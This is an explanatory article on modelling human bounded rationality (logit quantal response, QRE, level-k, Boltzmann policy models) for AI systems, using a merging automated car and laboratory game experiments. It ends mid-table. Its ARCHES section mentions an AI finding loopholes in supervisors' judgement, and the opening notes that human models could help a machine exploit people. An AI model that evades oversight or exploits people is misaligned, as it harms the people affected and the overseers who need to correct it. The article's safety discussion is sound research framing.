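# Modelling human bounded rationality in AI systems that must predict how people react

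## Why must an AI system predict how people will react to it?

When an AI system acts among people, its results depend on what they do next. The driver behind an automated car may or may not brake when the car moves towards a gap, and a pupil may read a tutoring program's hint or click past it. To choose its actions well, such a system needs a *human model*, the part that assigns a probability to each thing a person may do in a situation. Good human models are hard to build because people choose imperfectly and reason about one another only to a limited extent. This is called *bounded rationality*, decision-making limited by the time, information and reasoning a person has.

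In the 1990s, economists who studied laboratory games developed two main families of models of bounded rationality. Quantal response models assume that people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it. Level-k models assume that people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. Researchers in robotics and AI later adopted both. An accurate model of human error can help a machine cooperate with people, but it can also help the machine exploit them.

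### The merging car

Suppose an automated car's lane is about to end. A human driver is coming up in the next lane, and the car can merge in front of that driver or wait. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for whoever gets it. The car's payoff is +1 if it merges and the driver yields, −20 if it merges and the driver does not yield, and 0 if it waits.

The car has to choose before it knows what the driver will do, so it compares expected values. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Write p for the probability that the driver yields if the car merges. Then

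expected value of merging = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−20) = 21p − 20.

Waiting has a certain value of 0, so merging is better only if 21p > 20, which means p must be above 20/21, or about 0.952.

The payoffs fix everything in that inequality except p, which comes from the human model. If the model puts p at 0.97, merging has an expected value of +0.37 and the car merges. If it puts p at 0.93, the expected value is −0.47 and the car waits. The two estimates lead to opposite actions, although most people would describe both as "drivers nearly always let you in".

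Overestimating p can also be worse than underestimating it by the same amount. If the model gives 0.97 when the true value is 0.90, the car merges and loses 1.1 on average each time. If the model gives 0.90 when the true value is 0.97, the car waits and forgoes an average gain of 0.37. The threshold also rises with the possible harm. For a possible loss of L against a gain of 1, it is L/(L + 1), so a loss of 100 would require a p above 0.990. The worse the possible accident, the more the decision depends on how often people do something they hardly ever do, and data on such rare behaviour are the scarcest.

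### The driver has payoffs too

So far we have treated the driver as little more than a fixed probability of yielding. Now suppose the driver's utility is −1 for yielding (a few seconds lost), −20 for failing to yield, and 0 if the car waits.

| | Driver would yield | Driver would not yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges** | car +1, driver −1 | car −20, driver −20 |
| **Car waits** | car 0, driver 0 | car 0, driver 0 |

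This is a *leader–follower game*, in which one side moves first and the other sees the move and reacts. A player's *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. Once the car has merged, the driver's best response is to yield, because a payoff of −1 is better than −20.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The driver's strategy here is a plan for what to do if the car merges. In one equilibrium, the car merges and the driver yields. In another, the driver plans not to yield and the car waits. Waiting is the car's best response to that plan, and the driver loses nothing by holding the plan because the car never merges. Game theorists usually discard this second equilibrium by reasoning backwards from the last move. Once the car is in the lane, a driver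 who follows the payoffs will brake, so the driver's threat not to yield is not credible. A car programmed to reason this way sets p to 1 and merges every time.

### Two shortcuts that fail

To decide whether to merge, the car needs the probability p that the driver will yield *given that it merges*. The simplest way to avoid modelling people's limits is to treat the driver as an object, projecting the present speed and heading forward and planning around the result, but then p does not depend on what the car does. Suppose one driver in twenty happens to slow down at that spot when nobody is merging. A model built on this record sets p at 0.05, which makes the expected value of merging −18.95, so the car waits for every driver, though nearly all of them would have braked for it. The same fault can freeze a robot in a crowd. The model can also err in the other direction, when a gap that is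 open now closes because the driver sees the car's indicator and speeds up. Recordings of people merging in front of other people come closer to supplying the probability the car needs, though drivers may not treat an automated car as they treat one another.

How much of people's reactions a model has to include depends on the manoeuvre. For plain car-following, Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, think a simple model could be enough, provided its range of speeds and decelerations includes the rare late reaction and the rare hard stop. For merging, they think a model needs to include much more. Drivers keep to consistent goals, signal what they are about to do (with indicators, or just by drifting towards the line), and make room for others who signal, to the extent that local norms lead one to expect. Markkula and Dogar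 offer this list as a hypothesis based on how people drive around each other, and did not test it with measurements of their own. It is hard to see how a model could handle a merge without including drivers' tendency to make room.

The opposite shortcut treats the driver as a perfect reasoner who notices everything, works out the best response and takes it. The economist Herbert Simon, a lifelong critic of this picture, explained its appeal in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). It lets us predict behaviour "without stirring out of our armchairs", by deducing it from a description of the situation. That appeals to an engineer with no data on people. But Simon thought the classical theory could at best be patched up for stable conditions, where uncertainty and "outguessing" play no central part. Merging involves outguessing, because each side acts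 on a guess about the other.

For the car, p = 1 is a problem because it ignores the chance that a driver is looking at a phone, and the payoffs justify merging only if at most one merge in 21 fails. Markkula and Dogar make the same point about car-following, that an automated car will not be defensive enough if its model of the driver ahead is too benign.

### How far people depart from perfect reasoning

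The size of the departure depends heavily on how much a mistake costs. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had students play a series of games once each, for cash. In one, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a whole number of cents from 180 to 300 without seeing the other's choice. Both receive the lower number, and the player who named the higher number also pays the other a penalty R. If R is more than 1 cent, a player earns the most by naming a number just below the other's. So nobody should name 300, but then nobody should name 299 either, and so on down to 180, the only Nash equilibrium.

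The argument holds for any R above 1. Fifty students played once with a penalty R of 180 cents and again with R at 5 cents. With the large penalty, close to 80 percent chose the equilibrium, and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, about the same share made the highest possible claim, and the average was 280. Claims also moved away from the equilibrium as players gained experience. In a repeated version with a range of 80 to 200 and the same small penalty, the average claim rose from about 180 to 196 over the first five rounds.

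Another of Goeree and Holt's games has the same structure as the merge. The first player chooses a safe option or a risky one. If the first player takes the risk, the second player chooses between a move that is good for both and a move that hurts both. When the harmful move was expensive for the second player, most first players took the risk, and no second player chose the harmful move. When it cost the second player only 2 cents, most first players chose the safe option, and only about a third of the pairs reached the outcome that backward reasoning predicts. They then multiplied the other stakes by five but kept the cost of the harmful move at 2 cents. That share fell to 16 percent, and 80 percent of the pairs ended at the safe option.

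The cautious first players may have been right. *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (Beard and Beil, 1994) reports experiments on a similar two-player game, in which people often would not rely on the other player's self-interest even though nearly everyone did maximise. Even rare mistakes can justify this caution. With the merging payoffs, if other drivers respond correctly 19 times in 20, merging still has a slightly negative average payoff of −0.05.

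None of these percentages applies directly to driving, because a driver who fails to brake stands to lose far more than 2 cents, and commuters differ from students playing a game once. I expect the pattern to generalize better than the numbers: people follow the prediction for perfect reasoners when they would lose a lot by deviating, and deviate more when they would lose little. The Nash equilibrium can't account for this pattern because it assumes that players choose without error and that their beliefs about each other are correct. Quantal response drops the first assumption, and level-k drops the second.

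### Simon's alternative

Long before these experiments, Simon (1955) set out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has ample knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences, and the skill to calculate which action best satisfies them. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity. He wanted a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people actually have. He called this "limited" rationality in 1955. By his Nobel lecture he was calling it "bounded" rationality, a term that covered people who do not know all their options, are uncertain about outside events, or cannot work out the consequences of their actions.

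Simon's account of how people do choose has two parts, search and *satisficing*. People look through options one after another and stop at the first that meets their aspiration level, their standard for "good enough". Someone selling a house settles on an acceptable price and takes an offer that beats it. If no such offer comes, the seller lowers the standard. Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of searching. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight a side, allow about 10²⁴ sequences of play. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he cut the number to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

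The driver in the next lane has found a steady speed good enough for the last ten minutes, so the driver is not looking for a better option. Simon distinguished the options a person has from the options a person considers, and the driver may not consider braking until they notice the car. A driver like this can fail to yield without being reckless or hostile.

Satisficing explains why p is below 1, but it doesn't give the value of p, which the car needs. Simon conceded that when several options are good enough, it is very hard to predict which one a person will take, because no theory gives the order in which people examine them.

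### What people do and what they want

To make its decision, the car had to predict what the driver would do. Many AI systems also have to infer what people *want*, because they are supposed to act on it. This is a separate task that first requires a model of how people behave.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger's research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction and what technical work might prevent it, describes two law students who fail the same exam. An observer concludes that the student who reads slowly and has a poor memory tried and could not pass, but suspects that the student who reads fast and has an excellent memory was not interested. The students behaved identically, but the observer draws different conclusions about what they wanted because of different beliefs about their abilities.

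Critch and Krueger express this as an equation. Let B be the mapping from a person's preferences to their behaviour. Inferring preferences means finding those for which B(preferences) equals the observed behaviour. But B also depends on the person's beliefs, attention, memory and planning. A system that uses the wrong B will still infer preferences, but they will be incorrect.

An AI system that ignores human error can misjudge people's intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one driver in 100 wants to block merging cars and refuses to yield nine times in ten, while the other 99 are willing to let them in. A self-driving car is trying to merge, and the driver beside it has just failed to yield. If the car's model assumes that willing drivers never make mistakes, the probability that this driver is a blocker is 1. If the model allows that willing drivers overlook the car 4 times in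 100, the same observation gives a probability of 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0396), or about 0.19.

An AI system can predict what people will do without representing their goals. One way is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions.

### Why ARCHES treats this as safety research

"Predictive models of bounded rationality" is the fifth of the 29 research directions in ARCHES. Critch and Krueger ask for models that predict which decisions a given human or machine decision-maker can get right with its computing resources, and which are too hard for it. Ideally the models would give upper and lower bounds on the decision-maker's abilities as a function of those resources.

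This research direction matters for safety because other directions need it, though Critch and Krueger attach no catastrophe of its own to it. Preference learning is the clearest example, because a powerful system that reads people's mistakes as their wishes will pursue the wrong things, possibly without anyone noticing before its release. Human oversight also needs it, because supervisors must have enough capacity to stop an AI system from finding loopholes in their judgement. To check that they do, one would want a lower bound on the supervisors' abilities and an upper bound on the system's. Critch and Krueger would use similar bounds to estimate whether hackers could retrain a stolen system, and to limit the computing power of AI agents that work in groups with people.

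In 2020 they knew of no satisfactory theory that could provide this. One obstacle is that the laws of probability assume unlimited computation. Logically equivalent statements must have equal probability, but discovering that two statements are equivalent can take a vast amount of work, so no reasoner with finite resources can always obey the laws. The best attempt they cite, the "logical inductor" of Garrabrant and colleagues, comes to satisfy those laws over time, but it sets no upper limit on what a reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of the computation a task requires. They were also unsure whether success would be good on balance, since a working theory would speed up machine learning in general.

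Quantal response and level-k models do less than Direction 5 requires. They fit a few parameters to choices people have made, rather than deriving human limits from the computing power of a brain. This gives the merging car an estimate of p but is less useful to the designer of an oversight scheme.

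## How does quantal response model human mistakes?

Quantal response models keep the payoffs of ordinary game theory but assume that people choose every action with some probability, and better actions with higher probability, instead of always choosing the best one. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychologists such as Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce, who modelled experiments in which people judged which of two lights or two sounds was stronger. People's answers depended on the difference in strength and were somewhat random when the difference was small. Economists later replaced brightness and loudness with expected payoffs.

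### The logit formula

The most common version is the *logit* formula. Suppose a person has n actions with expected payoffs V₁ to Vₙ. Then

probability of action i = exp(λVᵢ) / (exp(λV₁) + exp(λV₂) + … + exp(λVₙ)),

where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two actions the formula shortens to

probability of action 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(V₁ − V₂))).

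The *precision* λ sets how strongly choices depend on payoffs. At λ = 0, every action is equally likely. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of the best action goes to 1, so the model approaches best response. Between these extremes, the odds of action 1 against action 2 are exp(λ(V₁ − V₂)), so widening the payoff gap by 1/λ multiplies the odds of the better action by about 2.7. Roboticists call the same formula *Boltzmann rationality* and usually write β for λ.

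One can derive the formula from people who do maximise, but over payoffs that they perceive with noise. Suppose a person perceives the two payoffs as V₁ + ε₁/λ and V₂ + ε₂/λ and takes whichever looks larger. The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, and a high λ shrinks them. The person then takes action 1 whenever

ε₂ − ε₁ < λ(V₁ − V₂).

How often that happens depends on the distribution of the noise. The logit formula comes from the *extreme value* distribution, in which ε falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Write d for λ(V₁ − V₂). If ε₁ happens to equal x, the person takes action 1 when ε₂ is below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(x + d))). Averaging this over all values of x, with the substitution t = exp(−x), gives

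∫ exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) dt, for t from 0 to infinity, = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

and that is the two-action formula. Normally distributed noise leads to the *probit* curve, which has a similar S shape.

Goeree and colleagues point out that economists more commonly interpret the noise as everything relevant that the analyst failed to observe, rather than as error. For example, a driver who refuses to yield because there is a sick child in the back seat may be choosing well, but if the car's engineers left that reason out of the payoffs, their estimate of λ will be lower. A low λ therefore means that the listed payoffs predict behaviour poorly, and we would need other evidence to conclude that people are careless.

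### The merging driver

In the merging example, the driver's payoff was −1 for yielding and −20 for failing to yield, a gap of 19. At λ = 0.5, a gap that wide implies about one failure in 13,000 merges. But a driver may not see the stakes that way. Suppose this driver thinks that holding speed has one chance in four of ending in the −20 outcome, and that otherwise the car will pull back at no cost to the driver. (The driver is wrong, because the car can't pull back once it has moved.) Not yielding now has an expected payoff of −5 in the driver's eyes, so yielding is better by 4, and

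p = 1 / (1 + exp(−4λ)).

The car's expected value of merging is 21p − 20, where p is the probability that the driver yields. At λ = 0.5, p is 0.881 and the expected value is about −1.50, so the car should wait. At λ = 1, p is 0.982 and the expected value is about +0.62, so the car should merge. Merging has a positive expected value only if the odds that the driver will yield are better than 20 to 1. Under the formula, those odds are exp(4λ) to 1, so λ must be above ln(20)/4, or about 0.75.

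If the car's loss from a failed merge were 100 instead of 20, the required λ would rise by only half, to about 1.15, because the logit formula makes mistakes exponentially rarer as the loss from them grows. That seems plausible for a driver who has seen the car and is deciding whether to brake. It is much less plausible for a driver looking at a phone, who doesn't know the consequences of a mistake and will make it just as often with a payoff gap of 19 as with a gap of 4. If 3 drivers in 100 are looking away, p can't exceed 0.97, however precise the other 97 are. The formula underestimates mistakes caused by inattention, so the car's model needs a separate term for them.

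### When both sides make mistakes

The driver reacts to a merge that is already under way, so the logit formula is enough to predict the reaction. When two people choose at the same time, each one's expected payoffs depend on how often the other makes mistakes, so each one's mistake rate depends on the other's. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey addressed this circularity in 1995 with *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), a state in which every player quantally responds to the others' actual behaviour. Players in a QRE choose with error but hold correct beliefs about how often the others take each action. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists in finite games and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as λ goes to infinity.

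Take a game in which Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch, and in which Row gains most from one particular match.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | Row 4, Column 0 | Row 0, Column 1 |
| **Down** | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 0 |

Row plays Up with probability a, and Column plays Left with probability b. Row expects 4b from Up and 1 − b from Down, so Up is better by 5b − 1. Column expects 1 − a from Left and a from Right, so Left is better by 1 − 2a. In the Nash equilibrium both players must be indifferent, because the other player could easily exploit anyone who settled on one action, so b = 0.2 and a = 0.5.

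Strangely, Row's payoff of 4 has no effect on what Row is predicted to do. If it were 40, Row would still play Up half the time, because Row's probability of playing Up is whatever keeps Column indifferent between its options, and Column's payoffs haven't changed.

For the QRE at λ = 1, put the two payoff gaps into the logit formula:

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5b − 1))),

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2a))).

These equations have no simple algebraic solution, but in this game they can be solved by alternating between them. If Column starts by playing Left half the time, Row's quantal response is to play Up with probability 0.82. Column then plays Left with probability 0.35, Row responds by playing Up with probability 0.68, and Column responds by playing Left with probability 0.41. The swings get smaller, and the probabilities settle at about 72 percent Up and 39 percent Left. The large payoff draws Row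 towards Up, and Column responds by playing Right more often, but too imprecisely to cancel the effect. At λ = 5 the equilibrium is closer to Nash, with 63 percent Up and 22 percent Left.

Goeree and Holt also had their students play three games of this kind, with payoffs in cents. In the symmetric version, Row got 80 for a match and 40 otherwise, and Column got 80 for a mismatch and 40 otherwise. They then changed only Row's payoff at (Top, Left), first to 320 and then to 44. The QRE column below gives the range of frequencies for Top that the logit equilibrium can produce across all values of λ, if both players have the same λ.

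| Row's payoff at (Top, Left) | Top, Nash | Top, logit QRE | Top, students | Left, Nash | Left, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 50–85% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 35–50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The students playing Row moved in the direction that QRE predicts and the Nash equilibrium excludes, but much further than the logit QRE allows. One likely reason is that QRE assumes correct beliefs about the other player, which nobody can learn from playing a game once. The fit is better when people play repeatedly against changing opponents. In one such experiment, described by Goeree and colleagues, the favoured match paid 10, and the Nash equilibrium again had Row choosing it half the time. In a second game, that match paid only 10/9. A QRE with one λ, estimated from both games together, correctly predicted that Row would choose the favoured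 match more than half the time in the first game. It also put Column on the correct side of its Nash prediction there, but missed the exact frequencies. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, got a very good fit across a variety of these games by adding risk aversion, which makes a large prize worth less than its face value. Some models of drivers also represent attitudes to risk.

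QRE can also predict behaviour far from both the Nash equilibrium and random choice, because one player's mistakes change the other's best choice. Monica Capra and colleagues had pairs of students act as sellers and choose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit. The higher-priced seller had to match the lower price and sold 0.2 of a unit in one version and 0.8 in the other. Undercutting always pays, so the Nash price is 60 in both versions. Prices averaged just under 70 in the 0.2 version and 121, above the midpoint of the range, in the 0.8 version. If a rival sometimes prices high by mistake and being undercut costs little, it makes sense to price fairly high too, which gives the rival a reason to go higher still. QRE predicts averages of 78 and 128. These are real predictions, because the λ behind them came from an earlier experiment with a different game.

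### Precision depends on the payoff scale

Because λ multiplies a payoff, its value depends on the payoff's units. A λ of 0.03 for payoffs in cents is equivalent to a λ of 3 for the same payoffs in dollars. The merging car's threshold of 0.75 therefore can't be interpreted until someone defines one unit of driver payoff, and an engineer can't simply copy λ from a laboratory study. Even with the units settled, Goeree and colleagues see no reason in general why a λ that fits one experiment should fit another with different people and different pay.

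Changing the units is bookkeeping, but the logit formula gives the same treatment to real increases in the stakes. Doubling every payoff has exactly the same effect as doubling λ. If yielding were better by 8 instead of 4, a driver with λ = 0.5 would yield with probability 0.982 instead of 0.881. People do seem to take more care when more is at stake, but not always by that much. McKelvey and Palfrey tested this in 1992 with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a pot and end the game or to pass, which doubles the money and gives the other player the larger share. By the fourth and last turn, taking was worth $3.20 to the player and passing $1.60. A quarter of those who got there still passed. (Some may have been generous, since passing gave the other player an extra $5.60, and the formula would count that as a mistake.)

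One remedy is a variant of Luce's rule that depends on the ratio of payoffs and not on their difference:

probability of action 1 = V₁^λ / (V₁^λ + V₂^λ).

Doubling both payoffs now leaves the predictions unchanged. Goeree and colleagues fitted this rule to the centipede data, and with λ at 1.16 it predicted taking rates of 16, 27, 37 and 69 percent over the four turns. The players' actual rates were 7, 38, 64 and 75 percent, so the rule captures the rise, but its prediction for the third turn is far too low. The rule also requires positive payoffs, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes its predictions even though the strategic situation is the same. The merging driver's payoffs are negative, so the car can't use this rule. The car's designers have to estimate λ from drivers, on the same payoff scale that the car will use.

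### Listing an action twice

The logit formula sums over a list of actions, so the prediction depends on how the modeller writes the list. If one action has utility 1 and another has utility 0, then at λ = 1 the better one has a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.731. If the modeller lists the worse action twice, under two names, the better one's probability drops to e/(e + 2), or 0.576, although the person's situation hasn't changed.

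This could change what the merging car does. At λ = 1 the driver yields with probability 0.982, which is above the threshold of 0.952, so the car goes. If an engineer splits "fail to yield" into holding speed, speeding up a little and speeding up a lot, all equally bad for the driver, the probability of yielding falls to 0.948 and the car waits.

Economists have known about the duplicates problem since at least 1960, and when the options are few and distinct they can avoid it by listing them carefully. A robot choosing among paths can't, because between any two paths there are infinitely many others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, respond by making similar options share their probability:

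probability of a path ∝ exp(reward of the path) / (total similarity of the path to all available paths),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the reward already includes λ. They measure similarity with a bell-shaped curve that falls off as two paths differ more in features such as length or distance from an obstacle. If two options are identical, each has a total similarity of 2 and so counts for half. That restores the 0.731 in the example above.

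An experiment tested the idea on people recruited online, who chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. A separate group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The ordinary formula predicts that the left share will fall to 23 percent, and LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5 percent. The actual share was 41 percent, which differs significantly from the ordinary formula's prediction but not from LESS's. However, this group had only 37 people, so the experiment can't rule out that the extra routes drew a few of them to the right.

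Duplicates also distort what a robot learns about people's preferences. With the ordinary formula, the robot learns too little from a demonstrated path that has many close alternatives, because the formula gives that path a low probability, and too much from a path that has few. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, then checked whether the robot reached the same conclusion when they varied the sample of alternative paths it compared. LESS was generally more consistent when the robot learned from a single demonstration and the sample was small, but the ordinary formula was more consistent when they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations. Nobody knew the 12 people's true preferences, so neither result shows which method was more accurate. LESS also needs somebody to choose the features that make two paths similar, so part of the problem moves from choosing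 the list of actions to choosing the features.

### Can QRE fit anything?

Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008) raised a more basic objection in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They proved that QRE, in its general form, can match any pattern of behaviour in any game where players choose simultaneously. In that form it rules out no behaviour in these games, so its record of good fits would be weak evidence for the theory.

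With a suitable choice of noise, quantal response can produce any rate of choosing the worse action. Suppose action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 is worth 2, and the person perceives the value of action 2 without error. The noise on action 1 is +2 nine times in ten and −18 the tenth time, so it averages zero. Nine times in ten, action 1 appears to be worth 3, so the person chooses the worse action 90 percent of the time.

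The logit formula rules this out because its noise terms are independent and follow the same distribution for every action. So two equally good actions must be equally likely, and a worse action can't be more likely than a better one. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) used such properties to define a *regular* QRE without a specific formula. In a regular QRE, better actions are more likely than worse ones, raising an action's payoff raises its probability, and probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.

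These conditions exclude most outcomes in the game of Row and Column above. Row must play Up more than half the time exactly when Column plays Left more than 20 percent of the time, and Column must play Left less than half the time exactly when Row plays Up more than half the time. Only 15 percent of the possible combinations satisfy both conditions, those with Up above 50 percent and Left between 20 and 50 percent. The students' choices in the 320-cent and 44-cent games both fall inside the corresponding regions, even though the logit formula cannot match them if both players have the same λ. It could match them if Row's λ were several times Column's, but that is hard to justify when the same kind of students play both roles.

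So the critique is correct about the general theory but has little force against the versions that people use. However, regular QRE makes much weaker predictions in some other games. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, it allows any rate of cooperation below one half. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, later developed a further generalisation that also avoids choosing a formula and predicts a set of outcomes instead of a point. Such weak predictions suit an economist who is testing a theory, but the merging car needs more precise ones. Regularity implies only that the driver yields more than half the time, and the car's decision depends on whether p is above or below 0.952. The car therefore needs a specific formula and a specific λ, and has to accept the risk that they are wrong.

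### Mistakes that repeat

The logit formula adds independent noise to each choice, so a person's past mistakes don't affect the next one, but real people have habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If the commuter's goal is known, Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B with high confidence for the fifth day.

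Whether refusals to yield are independent mistakes or a fixed habit matters whenever the car meets the same driver twice. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 88.1 percent of drivers always yield and the rest never do. Before the first merge, the right prediction is that an unknown driver will yield with probability 0.881, the same as if every driver made independent mistakes at λ = 0.5. If the driver refuses, the probability that they yield next time is 0 if refusals are a fixed habit, but still 0.881 if they are independent mistakes.

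Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the exponential formula to whole *policies*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In their model,

probability that a person has a given policy ∝ exp(λ × expected total reward of the policy).

This distribution, called the *Boltzmann policy distribution*, serves as a starting belief about an unfamiliar person. Each action the person takes shifts the belief, by Bayes' rule, towards policies that make that action likely. After four days of route A, policies that favour it are much more probable, so the model predicts route A on the fifth day.

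The distribution over policies is hard to compute because there are infinitely many policies. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes in the current situation and a random string of 1,000 numbers, with each string corresponding to one policy. Training rewards the network for producing policies that do well at the task and differ from one another. The researchers then draw 50,000 policies, play each one out, and train a second network on the results to predict a player's next action from everything the player has done so far. This requires no data from people, provided the designers know what people are trying to achieve.

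They tested the predictions on recordings of real pairs playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which had been trained on other people's games in the same kitchens. The new model adapted to each player using only the game in progress, which lasted roughly three minutes.

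Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing, so a model can score well by always predicting "stay". An appendix removes those actions, which makes the comparison less lopsided. Boltzmann rationality did better but remained behind the other two models, and the new model picked the right action slightly less often than behaviour cloning. The appendix also shows that the reward matters. A version that adapted to the player but started from random policies, with no knowledge of the task, looked good with the "stay" actions included but did poorly without them.

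The evidence on teamwork is weaker. Laidlaw and Dragan trained artificial partners on each model and paired them with a simulated human built by behaviour cloning. Partners trained on the policy distribution performed better than partners trained on Boltzmann rationality. But giving the policy-distribution partners a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the method is meant to learn a person's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are harder to train. They also warn that both models assume people are usually close to optimal, and may fail for someone who is very far from it.

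A later proposal, *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024), keeps more of the original formula but replaces the constant λ with a function of the situation, so that a person can be precise in one place and careless in another. This would describe a driver who copes well on an open road and badly at a crowded junction. It wouldn't describe the commuter who reliably takes the longer route, because any positive λ makes the shorter route more likely.

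## How do level-k models describe limited strategic thinking?

In a level-k model, each player thinks only a few steps ahead and believes, often wrongly, that the others think fewer steps ahead. The model doesn't require players to know how often the others make mistakes, as quantal response equilibrium (QRE) does.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

The usual introduction to level-k is a guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' choices. Whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, and players who tie share it.

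In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone picks 0. The average can't be above 100, so two thirds of it can't be above 66.7, and a player never gains by picking a higher number than that. If all players realise this, nobody picks above 66.7. Then two thirds of the average can't be above 44.4, so nobody should pick above 44.4 either. The next limits are 29.6 and 19.8, and repeating the argument forever leaves only 0.

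Another way to reason is to start from a rough idea of what the others will do. If they pick at random, the average will be about 50, and two thirds of 50 is 33.3. A player who expects the others to reason that far should pick two thirds of 33.3, which is 22.2. One more step gives 14.8. After k steps,

guess = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

It takes ten steps to get below 1, and no finite number of steps reaches 0. (A player's own number also counts towards the average, so in a group of 17 the best reply to an average of 50 among the others is 32.7, not 33.3.)

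### Nagel's experiment

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this game in four groups of 15 to 18. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round, and saw all the numbers and the average after each one.

The average in the first round was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the numbers were close to 33.3 or 22.2 (from 30 to 37, or from 20 to 25), and few fell between those ranges. At most a tenth of the players reasoned three or more steps ahead. Another tenth chose numbers above 67, which no reasoning about the other players can justify.

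Nagel ran other groups with different multipliers to find out where people's reasoning starts. With a multiplier of 4/3, one step from 50 gives 66.7, and the median choice was 66. Players in this version can't start by ruling out high numbers, because no number is too high to win, yet their choices still clustered around the steps from 50. Nagel concluded that most players start from 50 and work out a reply, rather than starting from 100 and ruling numbers out.

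In the two-thirds groups the numbers fell quickly over the next rounds, and by the fourth round the groups' medians were between 3 and 10. Nagel found little sign that the players had learned to think further ahead. The most common choice was still about two steps down, but from the previous round's lower average instead of from 50. A simpler rule described about 73 percent of the adjustments: players who had aimed too high relative to the previous average aimed lower the next time, and players who had aimed too low aimed higher.

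### Why guessing 0 loses

Two thirds of 36.7 is 24.5. A player who guessed 0 in the first round would have missed by 24.5, and anyone who guessed a number from 1 to 48 would have been closer. A guess of 33.3 misses by 8.8, 22.2 misses by 2.3, and 14.8 misses by 9.7. So thinking two steps ahead gave a closer guess than thinking one step ahead, and a third step made the guess worse.

Suppose an AI system joins the group. If it plays the Nash equilibrium, it guesses 0 and loses to most of the people, because 0 is the best response only if the others also guess 0 or close to it. If it instead assumes that people pick at random, it guesses 33.3 and probably loses as well. The system can therefore fail by either overestimating or underestimating how much people reason. To win, it needs to know roughly how many steps of reasoning the people in this group will take.

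### Level-k

Level-k turns this step-by-step reasoning into a model for any game. A *level-0* player does not reason about the others, and most modellers assume they choose each action with equal probability. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. A player with several equally good responses picks one at random. To predict a population's behaviour, the modeller estimates the share of people at each level and averages the levels' predictions, weighted by those shares.

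Real choices never fit the basic level-k model exactly, so modellers add errors. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) describes a version in which nobody is above level 2, and players at levels 1 and 2 sometimes fail to choose their best response. When they do, they are equally likely to take any of the other actions, however much this lowers their payoff. Players also ignore each other's mistakes, so a level-2 player expects a level-1 player to respond perfectly.

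Wrong beliefs can explain Row's choices in the matching games from Goeree and Holt's experiment. When the match at (Top, Left) paid Row 320 or 44 cents instead of 80, those choices were too extreme for a logit QRE with one λ to fit.

In the 320-cent version, Row still got 80 for the other match and 40 for a mismatch. A level-1 Row expects Column to choose at random, so Row plays Top, which is worth 180 on average, against 60 for Bottom. A level-1 Column also expects a random opponent, so Left and Right are equally good and Column picks either. A level-2 Row expects Column to choose Left and Right equally often, and also plays Top. A level-2 Column expects Top and plays Right to avoid a match. By the same reasoning, in the 44-cent version Row plays Bottom at levels 1 and 2, and a level-2 Column plays Left. In one hypothetical mix, 12 percent of the students are at level 0, 24 percent at level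 1 and 64 percent at level 2, with no errors.

| Row's payoff at (Top, Left) | Top, level-k | Top, students | Left, level-k | Left, students |
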